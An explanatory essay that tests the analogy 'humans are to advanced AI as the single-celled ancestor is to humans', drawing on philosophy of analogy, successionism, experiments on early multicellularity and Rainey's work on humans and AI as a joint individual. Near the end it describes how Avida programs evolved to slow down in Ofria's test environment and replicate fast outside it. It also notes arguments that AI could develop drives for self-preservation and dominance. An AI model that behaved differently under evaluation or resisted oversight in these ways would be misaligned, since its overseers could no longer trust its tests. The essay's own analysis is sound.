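# Humans and advanced AI compared with a single-celled ancestor and its descendants

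## The comparison and the arguments built on it

The ancestor comparison is the claim that humans are to a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) what the single-celled ancestor of animals is to humans. That ancestor, now extinct, had no brain and made no plans, yet its descendants include beings with abilities and values unlike anything in its own life. People who use the comparison think AI could surpass humans by a similar margin. Some of them conclude that humanity should stop or slow AI development, and others that humanity should let it continue.

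"Advanced AI" is a loose phrase. Several of the largest AI companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they share no definition of it, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out. OpenAI's charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Superintelligence FAQ* defines superintelligence, a stronger idea, as a mind much more intelligent than any human. The ancestor comparison needs something close to superintelligence, because a system that merely did most paid work more cheaply would not be as far beyond people as people are beyond a cell.

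Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend and value. This is difficult because developers train a modern system on examples and feedback instead of writing out its goals line by line, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they had in mind. If the ancestor comparison holds in full, nobody can align an AI that far exceeds its makers.

### Who has made the comparison

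Among prominent authors, Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, comes closest to making this comparison. Rees (2015) argued in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* that chemistry and metabolism limit what a living brain can do, that silicon escapes those limits, and that computers could therefore still develop as much as life did between single cells and people. Human thought would then be a "transient and primitive precursor" of machine thought. But escaping the limits of living brains does not show how far computers will develop.

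In a second essay, *Deep Time And The Far Future*, Rees wrote that the Sun has about six billion years left, which is long enough for greater changes than those between the first cells and humans, and that machine intelligence would speed them up. Both essays are about the size of the change, but the second also suggests that humans could steer it, which no cell could do. It describes humans as "the first known species with the power to mould its evolutionary legacy".

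The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the single cell to make a different point, about the speed of AI development. In a festival talk reported by Fortune (2023), he compared today's AI to an amoeba that could become a *T. rex* within 10 or 20 years. He said evolution took hundreds of thousands of years to make the same change, but the actual figure is at least several hundred million. Humans play no part in the change he describes, so the comparison has no bearing on whether makers can foresee what they make.

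*Superintelligence Is Cancer*, a forum essay, tells a parable about a bacterial film in which the cells argue over whether to create a "super-cell" free of the usual limits on growth. The pessimists predict that super-cells will eat all the other cells, and that any group that refuses to create them will lose to one that does. *The E. Coli Test for AI Alignment*, a forum post, invites anyone with a plan for aligning AI to try it on four or five bacteria under a microscope, with the human in the AI's role. The post argues that a person who cannot work out what it would mean to satisfy a bacterium's values should worry about how an AI would fare with human values. It concerns living bacteria and does not discuss descent.

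None of these authors sets out the whole argument, so a critic has to assemble it from their pieces.

### The argument and its two conclusions

1. A more capable AI would descend from humans, as humans descend from the single-celled ancestor.
2. The ancestor could not predict what its descendants would be able to do.
3. The ancestor could not understand what they do.
4. The ancestor could not settle what they would value.
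5. In the respects that explain these failures, humans stand to a more capable AI as the ancestor stood to humans.
6. Therefore humans cannot predict what such an AI could do, understand what it does, or settle what it values.

Premises 2 to 4 are trivially true, since a cell, like a pebble, predicts and understands nothing. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 5, the claim of likeness. The claim of descent also needs a defence. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson lets descendants inherit behaviour without inheriting the DNA that encodes it. A reader replied that very few evolutionary biologists would accept that use of the word.

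People have drawn opposite practical conclusions about a successor from this comparison. A successor is a being or population that takes over the leading role humans now have, whether or not humans survive.

- **The warning.** A successor with unforeseeable powers and unsettled values would probably serve human interests badly, so humans should prevent it or delay it.
- **The welcome.** It was good that the ancestor's line led to humans, and AI would be a further step of the same kind, so humans should not resist it.

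The warning that machines could succeed humans is older than computers. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* recounts how Samuel Butler's nineteenth-century novel *Erewhon* considers whether machines are the next stage of evolution, and how the people in the novel respond by destroying most of their machines. Some people today welcome the prospect. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", where most attendees thought of AI as humanity's rightful heir. This view is called successionism.

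Statement 6 alone implies neither conclusion, because it contains no judgement about what is good or bad. The case for welcoming a successor is also hard to reconcile with the claim that humans cannot foresee their descendants, because someone who cannot foresee a successor's values cannot promise that they will be better. The futures theorist John Smart offers a way around this problem in an interview with the symposium's organiser (Faggella, in *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*). He holds that intelligence advances through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital cognition. But if the stages are constrained, the next one is at least partly predictable, and the claim that humans cannot foresee their descendants must be dropped.

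The warning holds up better when we don't know what something will do, since that is an ordinary reason not to release it. Its weakness is the advice to prevent or delay advanced AI, which assumes a choice that no cell ever had. The parable of the super-cell has to include an invented debate among bacteria to provide that choice.

A person can also be glad of their own origins and still not want AI to succeed humanity. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* discusses chimpanzees evolving into humans, and its author would still rather see humanity's own descendants spread across the planets than an AI, even if they did so more slowly and with less total value by some objective count. The author would turn to an AI successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

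Other writers have drawn further lessons from the same stretch of evolution. *Superintelligence Is Cancer* ends by recommending cooperation, because ordinary cells reached the Moon by joining into bodies, while cells that throw off their limits become tumours. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* infers from the slow assembly of multicellular life that AI will advance gradually and merge with things that already exist. Since the same history has been used to support four different pieces of advice, it probably does not establish any of them on its own.

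### Three comparisons that people confuse with it

The first compares AI training with natural selection. Selection favoured apes that spread their genes, but the resulting humans eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good, and few of them aim at inclusive fitness (an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and those of relatives). By analogy, training an AI towards a goal may produce a system that pursues something else. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes this analogy, arguing that the rise of human intelligence was an enormous success in spreading genes. Both readings treat the maker as a process, whereas the ancestor comparison treats it as an organism. A different argument treats the AI systems themselves as the evolving population. Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection among them would breed drives for self-preservation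 and dominance. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* examines his argument.

A second comparison sets one species beside a more powerful one. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. *The Selfish Machine*, a forum essay, explains that gorillas are physically stronger than people yet live at their mercy, and that humans could end up in the same position under a superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes a similar comparison when he asks what it would be like for humans to be aligned with ants. Gorillas and ants did not make humans, so these comparisons are relevant to power but have little bearing on a maker's foresight.

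The third comparison is with parents and children. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* asks what happens to humanity if each generation, with AIs among the offspring, becomes smarter and more adventurous than its parents. The essay also notes that each person grew from a single cell. That cell is a fertilised egg, which already carries a human genome and ordinarily develops into a human, so it is a poor analogy for an ancestor whose descendants could have evolved in many different ways.

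| Comparison | Foresight | Control | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-celled ancestor and humans | None: a cell forms no expectations | Genes pass down, but no cell chooses where they lead | Direct descent over a vast number of generations |
| Natural selection and organisms | None: a process has no aims | Strong pressure on traits, with nobody directing it | None: selection is not an organism |
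| Gorillas and humans | Little, and beside the point, since gorillas did not make humans | Almost none | Cousins through a shared ancestor |
| Parent and child | Good in outline: the child will be human | Partial, through genes and upbringing | Direct descent over one generation |

People who build AI don't fit well in any of these rows. They are more like parents than cells, because they have aims and can test what they make. But they share no genes with AI, so they are biologically further from it than gorillas are from humans.

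### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. The two are alike in known respects, so a further feature of the source probably or plausibly belongs to the target too. Here the source is the ancestor's relation to humans, the target is humans' relation to a more capable AI, and the further feature is the maker's failure to predict, understand and settle the values of what it makes.

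Counting similarities is a bad way to judge such arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. No one has found a formal rule that separates good analogical arguments from bad ones. Bartha (2020), replying to the philosopher John Norton, agrees that no universal schema exists.

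In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a more useful method, which puts the two cases in parallel columns. Horizontal relations are the likenesses and differences between the columns, and vertical relations are the connections within each column, such as one feature causing another. Hesse required observable likenesses between the columns, causal vertical relations, and no essential property or cause of the source that the target is known to lack. Which properties are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn. According to the encyclopedia, Hesse's requirements are too strict. A mathematician who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can reasonably guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, though no causes are involved and boxes differ from rectangles in many ways.

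Paul Bartha built on this in 2010 by starting with the vertical relations. He requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the further feature (prior association), and reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target (potential for generalization). A difference that breaks the connection is a critical disanalogy, and it defeats the argument however many similarities remain.

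A woman in a block of flats grew tomatoes on her balcony and got no fruit. The man upstairs has the same variety, the same soil, the same blue pots and a balcony facing the same way, so he expects no fruit either. Whether his prediction is reasonable depends on why her plants failed. If the building opposite shaded them, the pots and soil hardly matter, and he should check the light. If his balcony is higher than the roof opposite and gets sun all afternoon, he no longer has grounds to expect failure. A difference in the colour of the railings would not weaken his prediction.

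The ancestor comparison therefore depends on why the ancestor could not predict or understand its descendants. Perhaps it failed because it had no mind. Humans do have minds, so in that case the argument about prediction and understanding fails. Or perhaps even a skilled biologist alive at the time could not have predicted the results of hundreds of millions of years of mutation, selection and accident. In that case having a mind does not help much, and it matters whether the development of AI resembles that process.

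The answer may also differ from premise to premise. On values, commenters on *The E. Coli Test for AI Alignment* pointed out that humans will have designed the AI, can answer its questions, and can say which slightly wiser versions of themselves they would trust, none of which bacteria can do. These differences look critical if the claim is that humans cannot begin to pass on their values. Whether humans could finish passing them on is a separate question, and one commenter allowed that the process might stall or go somewhere crazy.

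The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between analogies that make a conclusion more probable and analogies that only show it deserves investigation. The ancestor comparison easily meets the second, lower standard, since life's abilities have changed in large and unforeseen ways before, but people who use it generally want it to make their conclusion more probable.

### Who judges the advance

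Anyone who welcomes a successor on these grounds must believe that the development from cell to human was an improvement. Bertrand Russell questioned whether that judgement was impartial in a 1914 Oxford lecture, which he reprinted in *Mysticism and Logic and Other Essays* (Russell, 1917). He was criticising philosophers who had drawn a law of universal progress from biology, and who held that life's development from the protozoon, a single-celled organism, to the philosopher was plainly an advance. "Unfortunately it is the philosopher, not the protozoon, who gives us this assurance," Russell remarked, adding that an impartial outsider might not agree.

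He illustrated the point with a story from the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzŭ. A Grand Augur promises some pigs three months of fattening and a place on a carved sacrificial dish. He considers that the pigs might prefer to live on bran, then sets their view aside in favor of his own. The pigs resemble humans facing a successor more closely than the protozoon does, because pigs, unlike a protozoon, have a point of view and can mind what they lose.

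Another of Russell's objections bears on anyone who extrapolates from cell to human to AI. An extraterrestrial who had watched only one human, and only up to the age of twenty-one, might conclude that people grow taller and wiser without end.

The problem of who judges applies to the warning too, since humans who call their own replacement a disaster are judging from their own side. An impartial standard would help, if there is one. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) on what humanity's "digital descendents" might value draws on David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought desires were beyond rational criticism, so a cleverer being need not want better things. Kant thought that reason itself imposes moral requirements, which gives some hope that a more rational successor would recognise them. Even then, humans would have to trust their own moral sense to tell whether it had. In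 *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss the argument that natural selection made some human values unreliable guides to what is right, and they contend that nobody can solve alignment without addressing this argument. If it is sound, it counts against the philosopher's pride in having outgrown the protozoon, and perhaps equally against the human wish to stay in charge.

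## What the single-celled ancestors of animals were and what became of them

The single-celled ancestor of animals lived more than 600 million years ago, when life was already about three billion years old. It was a eukaryote, a cell with a nucleus and mitochondria, the small bodies that supply a cell's energy. Bacteria have neither, and are much more distantly related to this ancestor than humans are.

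Nobody has a precise date for the first animal. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (Ruiz-Trillo, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2026) reports that molecular clocks, which estimate dates from genetic differences between living species, put the origin of animals nearly 200 million years before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Fossils of most major animal groups appear in rocks from the start of the Cambrian, within 20 to 25 million years of one another, which once suggested that animals arose suddenly. On the molecular-clock view, these fossils record a later spread of new body plans, and the first animals left few traces because they were probably small and soft.

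### Evidence from living relatives

Biologists reconstruct the ancestor by comparing animals with their closest single-celled relatives. If both have a gene, their common ancestor probably had it too. The closest relatives are the choanoflagellates, more than 250 species of water-dwelling cells that eat bacteria. Each cell has a whip-like tail surrounded by a collar of fine projections. The filastereans, amoeba-like cells that include *Capsaspora owczarzaki*, are slightly more distantly related to animals.

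Animals and choanoflagellates share an ancestor, so it is wrong to say, as people sometimes do, that animals descended from choanoflagellates. Since that ancestor lived, choanoflagellates have been evolving for as long as humans have. They also lack some genes that animals share with other single-celled relatives.

Such losses can make genes look newer than they are if biologists compare too few species. Before 2018 biologists had published only two choanoflagellate genomes, both from species that had lost an unusual number of old genes. In *Gene family innovation, conservation and loss on the animal stem lineage*, Richter, Fozouni and colleagues (2018) catalogued the genes of 19 more species. They found that about 372 gene families previously thought unique to animals were older than animals. These include Notch and Delta, which neighbouring animal cells use to signal to each other.

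But many genes were new. About 1,944 gene families arose on the line leading to animals after it split from the choanoflagellates, though only 39 of them are present in all 21 animals that Richter and colleagues compared. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues cite a much lower estimate of 25 genes unique to animals. The estimates probably differ because one counts every family that arose on the line and the other counts only those that nearly all animals have kept. The number of new genes can't explain why animals became so different, because the choanoflagellates gained even more on their own line, about 2,463 families, and remained mostly single-celled.

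The ancestor already had many of the genes that hold an animal body together. In *The origin of animals* (2021), Ros-Rocher, Pérez-Posada and colleagues infer that it had cadherins, which bind animal cells to one another, and integrins, which bind cells to the material around them. It also had parts of several signalling systems and many of the proteins that switch genes on and off. It probably lacked some of the signals that animals use to lay out a body, such as Wnt and Hedgehog.

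Some of the genes that animals use for multicellular life may help a single-celled relative of animals form clusters. In *A unicellular relative links aggregative multicellularity to animal origins*, Li, Dharamshi and colleagues (2026) grew *Ministeria vibrans*, a free-living marine filasterean, with a single species of bacterium. It gathered into clusters of hundreds of cells, which lasted at least 60 days. Clusters formed even when the researchers blocked cell division, so separate cells must have come together. The genome contains 521 probable counterparts of genes that animals use for multicellular life: 68 for adhesion, 400 for signalling and 53 for gene regulation. The activity of 332 of them changed significantly as the clusters formed, and most of the adhesion and signalling genes among these became more active. Li and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and that they have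 not yet shown which genes the clusters need.

*Capsaspora* cells also gather into clusters, as do the cells of some choanoflagellates. In *Clonal-aggregative multicellularity tuned by salinity in a choanoflagellate*, Ros-Rocher, Reyes-Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied one such species, *Choanoeca flexa*, in splash pools on the coast of Curaçao. Its cells form curved sheets by dividing without separating, by joining other cells, or by both. As a pool evaporates and becomes saltier, the sheets break up into single cells. The researchers added water to soil from six dried-out pools that had held sheets, and recovered living sheets from two of them.

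Ros-Rocher and colleagues concluded in a 2021 review that the ancestor probably ate bacteria, changed between several cell forms in response to its conditions, and spent at least one stage of its life as a multicellular group. If so, it was single-celled for much of its life but not all of it. The difference between that cell and a human is still enormous, but smaller than it seems when the ancestor is pictured, as it usually is in this comparison, as a simple speck. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues propose that most of the parts existed first and that the decisive change was a new way of coordinating them, much as cameras and music players existed before smartphones.

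### How cells become a body

A group of cells can form either when dividing cells fail to separate, which makes a clone, or when separate cells join up. Animals, land plants and fungi, the best-known complex organisms, all develop by division from one founding cell.

Kinship helps to explain why. Most cells in an animal will leave no descendants outside the body, so for a body to evolve, selection has to favour cells that give up reproducing on their own. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the condition for a helper that raises siblings in place of its own offspring:

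*b* × *r*(sib) > *c* × *r*(off)

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings that the helper's work produces, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and the two *r* terms are its genetic relatedness to siblings and to offspring. In a clone both *r* terms equal 1, so helping spreads whenever *b* is greater than *c*. For example, a cell that gives up two daughter cells and enables its sisters to produce three more passes on more copies of its genes. If the helper is unrelated to the cells it helps, the left side is zero and helping does not spread, however large *b* is.

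This is the traditional reason for doubting that animals began as gatherings of separate cells. Li and colleagues reply that cooperating cells can survive among cheats if the cells stay in place and whole groups compete with each other. They suggest that gathering kept the relevant genes in use until clonal bodies began to use them, but they do not claim that gathering alone made the first animal.

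Once cells live together, they can divide the work. Single-celled relatives of animals change from one form to another over time, and each form must be able to survive alone. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues imagine a hollow ball or cup in which two forms exist at once, with outer cells that protect and inner cells that digest. Each type can then lose abilities that the other supplies, and after enough losses neither can live alone. This is a hypothesis, since no one has yet found a single-celled relative that forms a stable body with its cell types in a regular arrangement.

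Most animals also pass through a bottleneck in every generation, because each new body grows from one fertilised egg. A mutation that makes cells multiply in ways that harm their neighbours may spread within one body. But if the mutation gets into an egg, every cell of the next body carries it, so there are no cooperative neighbours left to exploit and the body as a whole does badly.

Biologists call such cells cheats, though the cells have no intentions. Cancer is the familiar example. Bourke argues that cheating hardly mattered at the start, because small clones go through few cell divisions and so collect few mutations. Cheating became a danger as bodies evolved to be larger, and large bodies had to evolve ways to control it. These controls sometimes fail, and some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish pass from one animal to another and have become long-lived lineages, as Rainey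 describes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026).

This process is a major transition, an evolutionary change in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger individual. The biologist David Queller divided these transitions into two kinds. In one, the fraternal transition, relatives join, as cells did in the first animals and insects did in ant colonies. The parts begin alike and specialise later.

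In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated. The complex cell arose this way, when an archaeon (a microbe that resembles a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life) merged with a bacterium whose descendants became the mitochondria. The partners bring different abilities from the start, and the difficulty is linking their reproduction so that neither can prosper by harming the other. Rainey also asks whether humans and AI could become a joint individual.

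### Multicellular yeast in the laboratory

The early steps toward multicellularity can be quick. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast in liquid. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, or after the first week spun them briefly in a centrifuge, then moved only the bottom 100 microlitres into fresh liquid. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to be carried over. After 60 transfers, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

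The clusters formed because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers. A single mutation that disables the gene *ACE2* is enough to cause this, and clusters can evolve in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. Clusters reproduce when a branch breaks off. Because every branch traces back to one cell, the cluster's shape alone creates a genetic bottleneck, without any special adaptation against cheats.

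A simple division of labour followed. As large clusters evolved, more of their cells underwent programmed cell death, and the dead cells seem to have acted as weak points where branches could snap. In one population, the offspring shrank from about 40% of the parent's size to less than 20%. Smaller offspring grow faster for their size, and a cluster can make more of them. Ratcliff and colleagues interpret this as some cells dying to help the cluster reproduce, though it is much simpler than the division of labour among an animal's many cell types.

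*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports a similar experiment on a dairy yeast whose lineage separated from baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. All ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations, so the result is not unique to baker's yeast.

A longer experiment tested whether such clusters could keep growing. In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) began with yeast that formed snowflakes because they had deleted its *ACE2* gene. Over 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations, they selected for fast sinking in 15 populations, five of which could not use oxygen.

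In the five populations that did not use oxygen, the average cluster grew from about 100 cells to about 450,000. Its radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a roughly 20,000-fold increase in volume, and the largest clusters were more than a millimetre across. The cells became longer, which at first reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later the branches tangled, so a cluster held together even when individual links broke. The clusters had been weaker than gelatin but became as tough as wood. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because too little oxygen reached the inner cells of larger clusters.

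These experiments show what can happen under strong selection, but they are weak evidence about how animals began. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that sinking was a convenient way to select for size and was not meant to represent any particular condition in nature. Even the giant clusters have no organs or body plan. The experiments fit with the estimate, reported in Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*, that multicellular life arose independently at least 25 times. All living animals, however, come from a single origin. Groups of cells seem to form fairly easily, but the evolution of animals may have required a rare series of circumstances.

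### What became of the ancestor

A warning that humans will go the way of the single cell could mean that humans will die out, live on beside something more capable, or become parts of it. Something like all three happened in the history of animals.

The ancestral population no longer exists. No population from 600 million years ago survives unchanged, whether or not it had descendants with brains, so we can infer little about this one's descendants from its disappearance alone. There is no evidence that early animals wiped out their single-celled ancestors. A population can also disappear by changing into something else, even if every generation reproduces.

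Single-celled life still thrives. Choanoflagellates live in waters across the world. The last ancestor they shared with animals may have been the single-celled ancestor in this comparison, in which case one population gave rise to both humans and cells that still live mostly alone. Ruiz-Trillo and colleagues count animals as only one of about 100 major lineages of eukaryotes.

The biomass figures below, measured as the carbon in living things, give a sense of scale. They come from a table in *Do Bio-Ethanol and Synthetic Ethanol Produced from Air-Captured CO2 Have the Same Degree of "Greenness" and Relevance to "Fossil C"?*, which takes them from earlier work.

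| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450–460 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| Fungi | 12 |
| Archaea | 7 |
| Protists (mostly single-celled eukaryotes) | 4 |
| Animals, including humans | 2 |
| Humans | 0.06 |

Bacteria, archaea and protists together outweigh animals about forty to one, though *The sizes of life* puts the uncertainty for the smallest organisms at about two orders of magnitude. Most of these microbes are only distant cousins of the single-celled ancestor, so their success shows that other kinds of life can thrive alongside animals, but not that the ancestor's own line prospered. Biomass also does not measure power, since humans make up a tiny share of it and have still cleared forests and driven species to extinction.

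Cells also live on inside bodies. Every human cell descends from the single-celled ancestor through an unbroken series of divisions and fusions, and many of its genes for adhesion and signalling are older than animals. But these cells have lost their independence, since nearly all of them die with the body and only eggs and sperm can begin another. Whether this counts as survival depends on what was meant to survive. It is certainly a poor model of what most people want for themselves, and whether cells have values that could be preserved is a separate question.

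The yeast experiments come closest to a direct test of displacement. When Bozdag and colleagues put evolved giant clusters in a tube with their microscopic ancestor and selected for sinking, the clusters went from 52% of the population to 99.9% in three days. In the 2012 experiment, snowflake yeast had a 34% fitness advantage over single cells under the same kind of selection. Without that selection it appeared to have a 10% disadvantage, though that result fell just short of statistical significance. Descendants can therefore replace their ancestors very quickly if both depend on the same resources and conditions favour the descendants, but the older form can compete successfully under other conditions.

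The ancestor comparison alone is therefore not enough to predict that AI would displace humans. That prediction requires evidence about what AI systems would compete with humans for and how well humans could do without it. The survival of microbes offers little reassurance either, because bacteria can live on things animals cannot use and in places animals cannot reach, while humans have no similar refuge.

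## Whether AI would be a descendant, a separate lineage or part of a joint organism

Humans descend from the single-celled ancestor through an unbroken line of cells, but an AI system has no cells or genes. Anyone who says that AI would descend from humans must therefore mean "descend" in another sense, and whether the claim holds depends on that sense.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for seeing AI as a descendant in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected machines to become as complex as people and then surpass them, and he thought people could take pride in such descendants. In his view, each generation already passes much to the next through culture, and intelligent machines could continue this without human bodies. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has since called AIs humanity's offspring.

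### Wide descent

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) offers a definition for the metaphor of "mind children". His concept of "wide descent" includes descent through technology and culture as well as biology.

The philosopher Roden distinguishes two senses of "human". In the narrow sense, humans are members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The "Wide Human" is the network of people and the languages, laws, cities and machines they live by. Anything that depends on this network and contributes to it is human in the wide sense. His examples include domesticated animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes.

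An entity is a wide descendant of humans if it results from a technically mediated process and meets either of these conditions:

- some part of the Wide Human caused it, whether that part is biological, technological or a mixture of the two;
- another wide descendant caused it.

The second condition makes the definition recursive. If people build an AI and that AI designs another, the second AI is also a wide descendant, and so is anything it designs.

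Roden defines descent this broadly for two reasons. First, anyone concerned about what comes after humans should consider more than biological children, because people might give their children artificial genes, copy minds into computers or build AIs that build further AIs. Second, technology helped to make humans what they are. Dairy farming, which Roden dates to about 10,000 BC, favoured people who could digest milk as adults, so the first herders unintentionally changed their descendants' bodies. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has proposed that early symbols similarly favoured brains that were good at learning language.

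The historical reason is weaker than it seems. Milk changed which genes spread among the herders' descendants, but those genes still passed from parent to child in the usual way. AI involves no such genetic inheritance.

The definition is also very broad. A toothbrush results from a technical process that people caused, so it is a wide descendant of humans. Roden can accept this, since he wanted to leave the nature of future beings open, and he says that a wide descendant need not be human in either sense. But because the definition includes toothbrushes, we can't infer anything about what an advanced AI would be like from its being a wide descendant. The definition also doesn't fit the single-celled ancestor, because no technical process linked it to its descendants until some of them began to make tools. A meaning of "descends from" that covered both cases would be little more specific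 than "came from".

Roden cares more about whether a descendant can function independently of humans. In his terms, a wide descendant becomes posthuman when a technical change lets it function and replicate outside the human network, or when it descends from something that has already left that network. He describes a descendant that leaves the network as going "feral". In 2013 he noted that AI could not do this, because people had to build, maintain and power the machines. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but they still run on chips and electricity that people supply.

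### What an AI system inherits

Even without genes, something passes from people to AI systems, because large language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. Emmett Shear, a technology entrepreneur who briefly ran OpenAI, says in an interview with McKenzie, *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, that a language model writes poetry the way a baby cries, because it is made out of language as people are made out of biology.

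Learning from human writing does not clearly count as inheritance. Biologists speak of heredity when offspring resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation. A model trained on the writing of millions of people has no particular parents to resemble. It takes in something closer to a written culture, including the cruelty and nonsense. Similarly, someone who learns Latin from Cicero's speeches may pick up his sentence rhythms without becoming his descendant.

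Developers then test a model's behaviour and adjust the model towards the responses they prefer. This can make it more agreeable to people, but a pigeon breeder also shapes pigeons without being their ancestor. AI systems also work inside companies, markets and legal systems that people built. If they inherit these at all, they do so in the way an heir inherits a house, which doesn't require being related to the previous owner.

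The case for literal descent is stronger from one AI model to the next. Developers retrain and update their models, and later versions keep the improvements. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey likens this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives. If successive models form a lineage, the people who make them are not part of it.

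Alternatively, AI may be an artefact, and calling it a descendant may be a figure of speech, like calling an invention a brainchild. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, grants much of this, noting that humans vary, reproduce and have offspring that resemble them, while AI devices do not reproduce. He also considers the objection that AI is no more special than a hammer, which also affects its users' survival and has a design that people hand down and improve. He answers that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI can learn and respond at once, so people and AI could come to depend on each other much faster. That is a good reason to expect dependence, but it does not establish kinship, since a sheepdog also learns and responds.

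The ancestor comparison's claims about foresight can hold even if AI is not a descendant of humans. People would have at least as much trouble predicting an advanced AI found inside a meteorite as one they had built. The case for welcoming AI as a successor is weakened more without descent, because much of its appeal comes from the thought that a successor would be family. Even literal descent might not justify that comfort, since some cancers kill the body whose cells they descend from.

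### Embedded, escaped or incorporated

Rainey (2026) asks what can become of a new thing that a lineage produces from within itself, which is more useful than asking what to call AI.

Something new that a lineage produces usually remains part of that lineage. When a cell accidentally makes an extra copy of a gene, the copy may change and take on a new function, but it still reproduces only when the cell does. Tools and languages spread in their own ways and can change which people have children, but they need people to use and teach them. On this view, AI has so far belonged in the same group as tools and languages, though it is unusually powerful.

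Occasionally a cancer becomes transmissible, meaning that its living cells move from one animal to another and keep growing there. Dogs pass one such cancer on mainly by mating, Tasmanian devils spread a facial tumour by biting each other, and cancer cells travel between clams or mussels through seawater. The tumour cells in a newly infected dog descend from the animal in which the cancer began, which may have died long ago, rather than from the dog's own tissues. Rainey counts transmissible cancers as a new lineage because their cells mutate, compete and evolve as a population of their own.

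The transmissible cancer found in dogs is literally descended from a dog, yet it lives as a parasite on dogs. Its ancestry did not make it resemble a dog or serve dogs' interests. AI's connection to people is much looser than biological descent, so its human origin alone is a poor reason to expect goodwill. The cancer does not show that AI would turn against people either, because tumours evolve without anyone designing or testing them.

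An AI lineage that escaped in this way would have to copy itself and vary. In a magazine essay, Rainey (2023) describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to control programs that did both. The programs ran in Avida, a platform where small pieces of code replicate, mutate and compete for processor time. To stop faster replicators from taking over, Ofria tested each new mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it grew faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that paused in the test environment and replicated quickly once they were back among the others. When Ofria then varied the test at random, mutants evolved that hedged their bets.

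These programs are much simpler than modern AI, and nobody had trained them to be useful to people, so they are weak evidence of how an AI lineage would behave. But they show that selection can defeat a safety test even when nothing in the population is intelligent enough to plan a deception.

The remaining possibility is that AI becomes part of a new joint individual. Rainey's closest precedent comes from experiments on microbes, in which some mutant cells exploit the simple group they live in. Under the right conditions, those same cells can found new groups, somewhat as eggs and sperm do, so what began as cheating becomes part of the group's life cycle.

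In what Rainey calls an autogenic transition in individuality, a component that arose within a lineage becomes part of what parents reliably pass to offspring, so the combination itself reproduces and evolves. But his microbial precedent involves living cells from a single lineage, and he offers no past case of a manufactured object becoming part of a new organism.

### Three routes to a joint individual

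A person and an AI system count as one evolutionary individual only if the combination reproduces, so using AI every day is not enough. There must be many such combinations, and they must differ from one another and leave new combinations that resemble them. Since AI devices don't reproduce, in his 2023 paper Rainey looks for something outside them that could enable the combinations to reproduce, which he calls a scaffold.

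He illustrates the idea with an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two types of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green, so that an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of these communities, took two samples of about 100 cells from each, and used them to start the next 60. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over completely after 35 rounds, but the mixtures survived when they chose the yellowest communities.

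An outside rule can therefore keep two partners together even though one would otherwise outgrow the other. But the mixtures lasted because the researchers kept choosing them. The further claim that such partners would evolve ties strong enough to keep them together without the rule rests on mathematical models.

Rainey's 2026 paper sets out three ways in which humans and AI might get this far.

**Persistent AI.** Large AI systems could last for generations, changing as developers update them but never reproducing. By influencing what people read and decide, they could alter which people thrive and have children. This scenario is the closest of the three to present conditions because it requires only lasting systems and widespread dependence on them. It also goes the least far toward a joint organism, because the combination of human and AI has no offspring. Rainey allows a borderline case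 in which institutions ensure that people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems.

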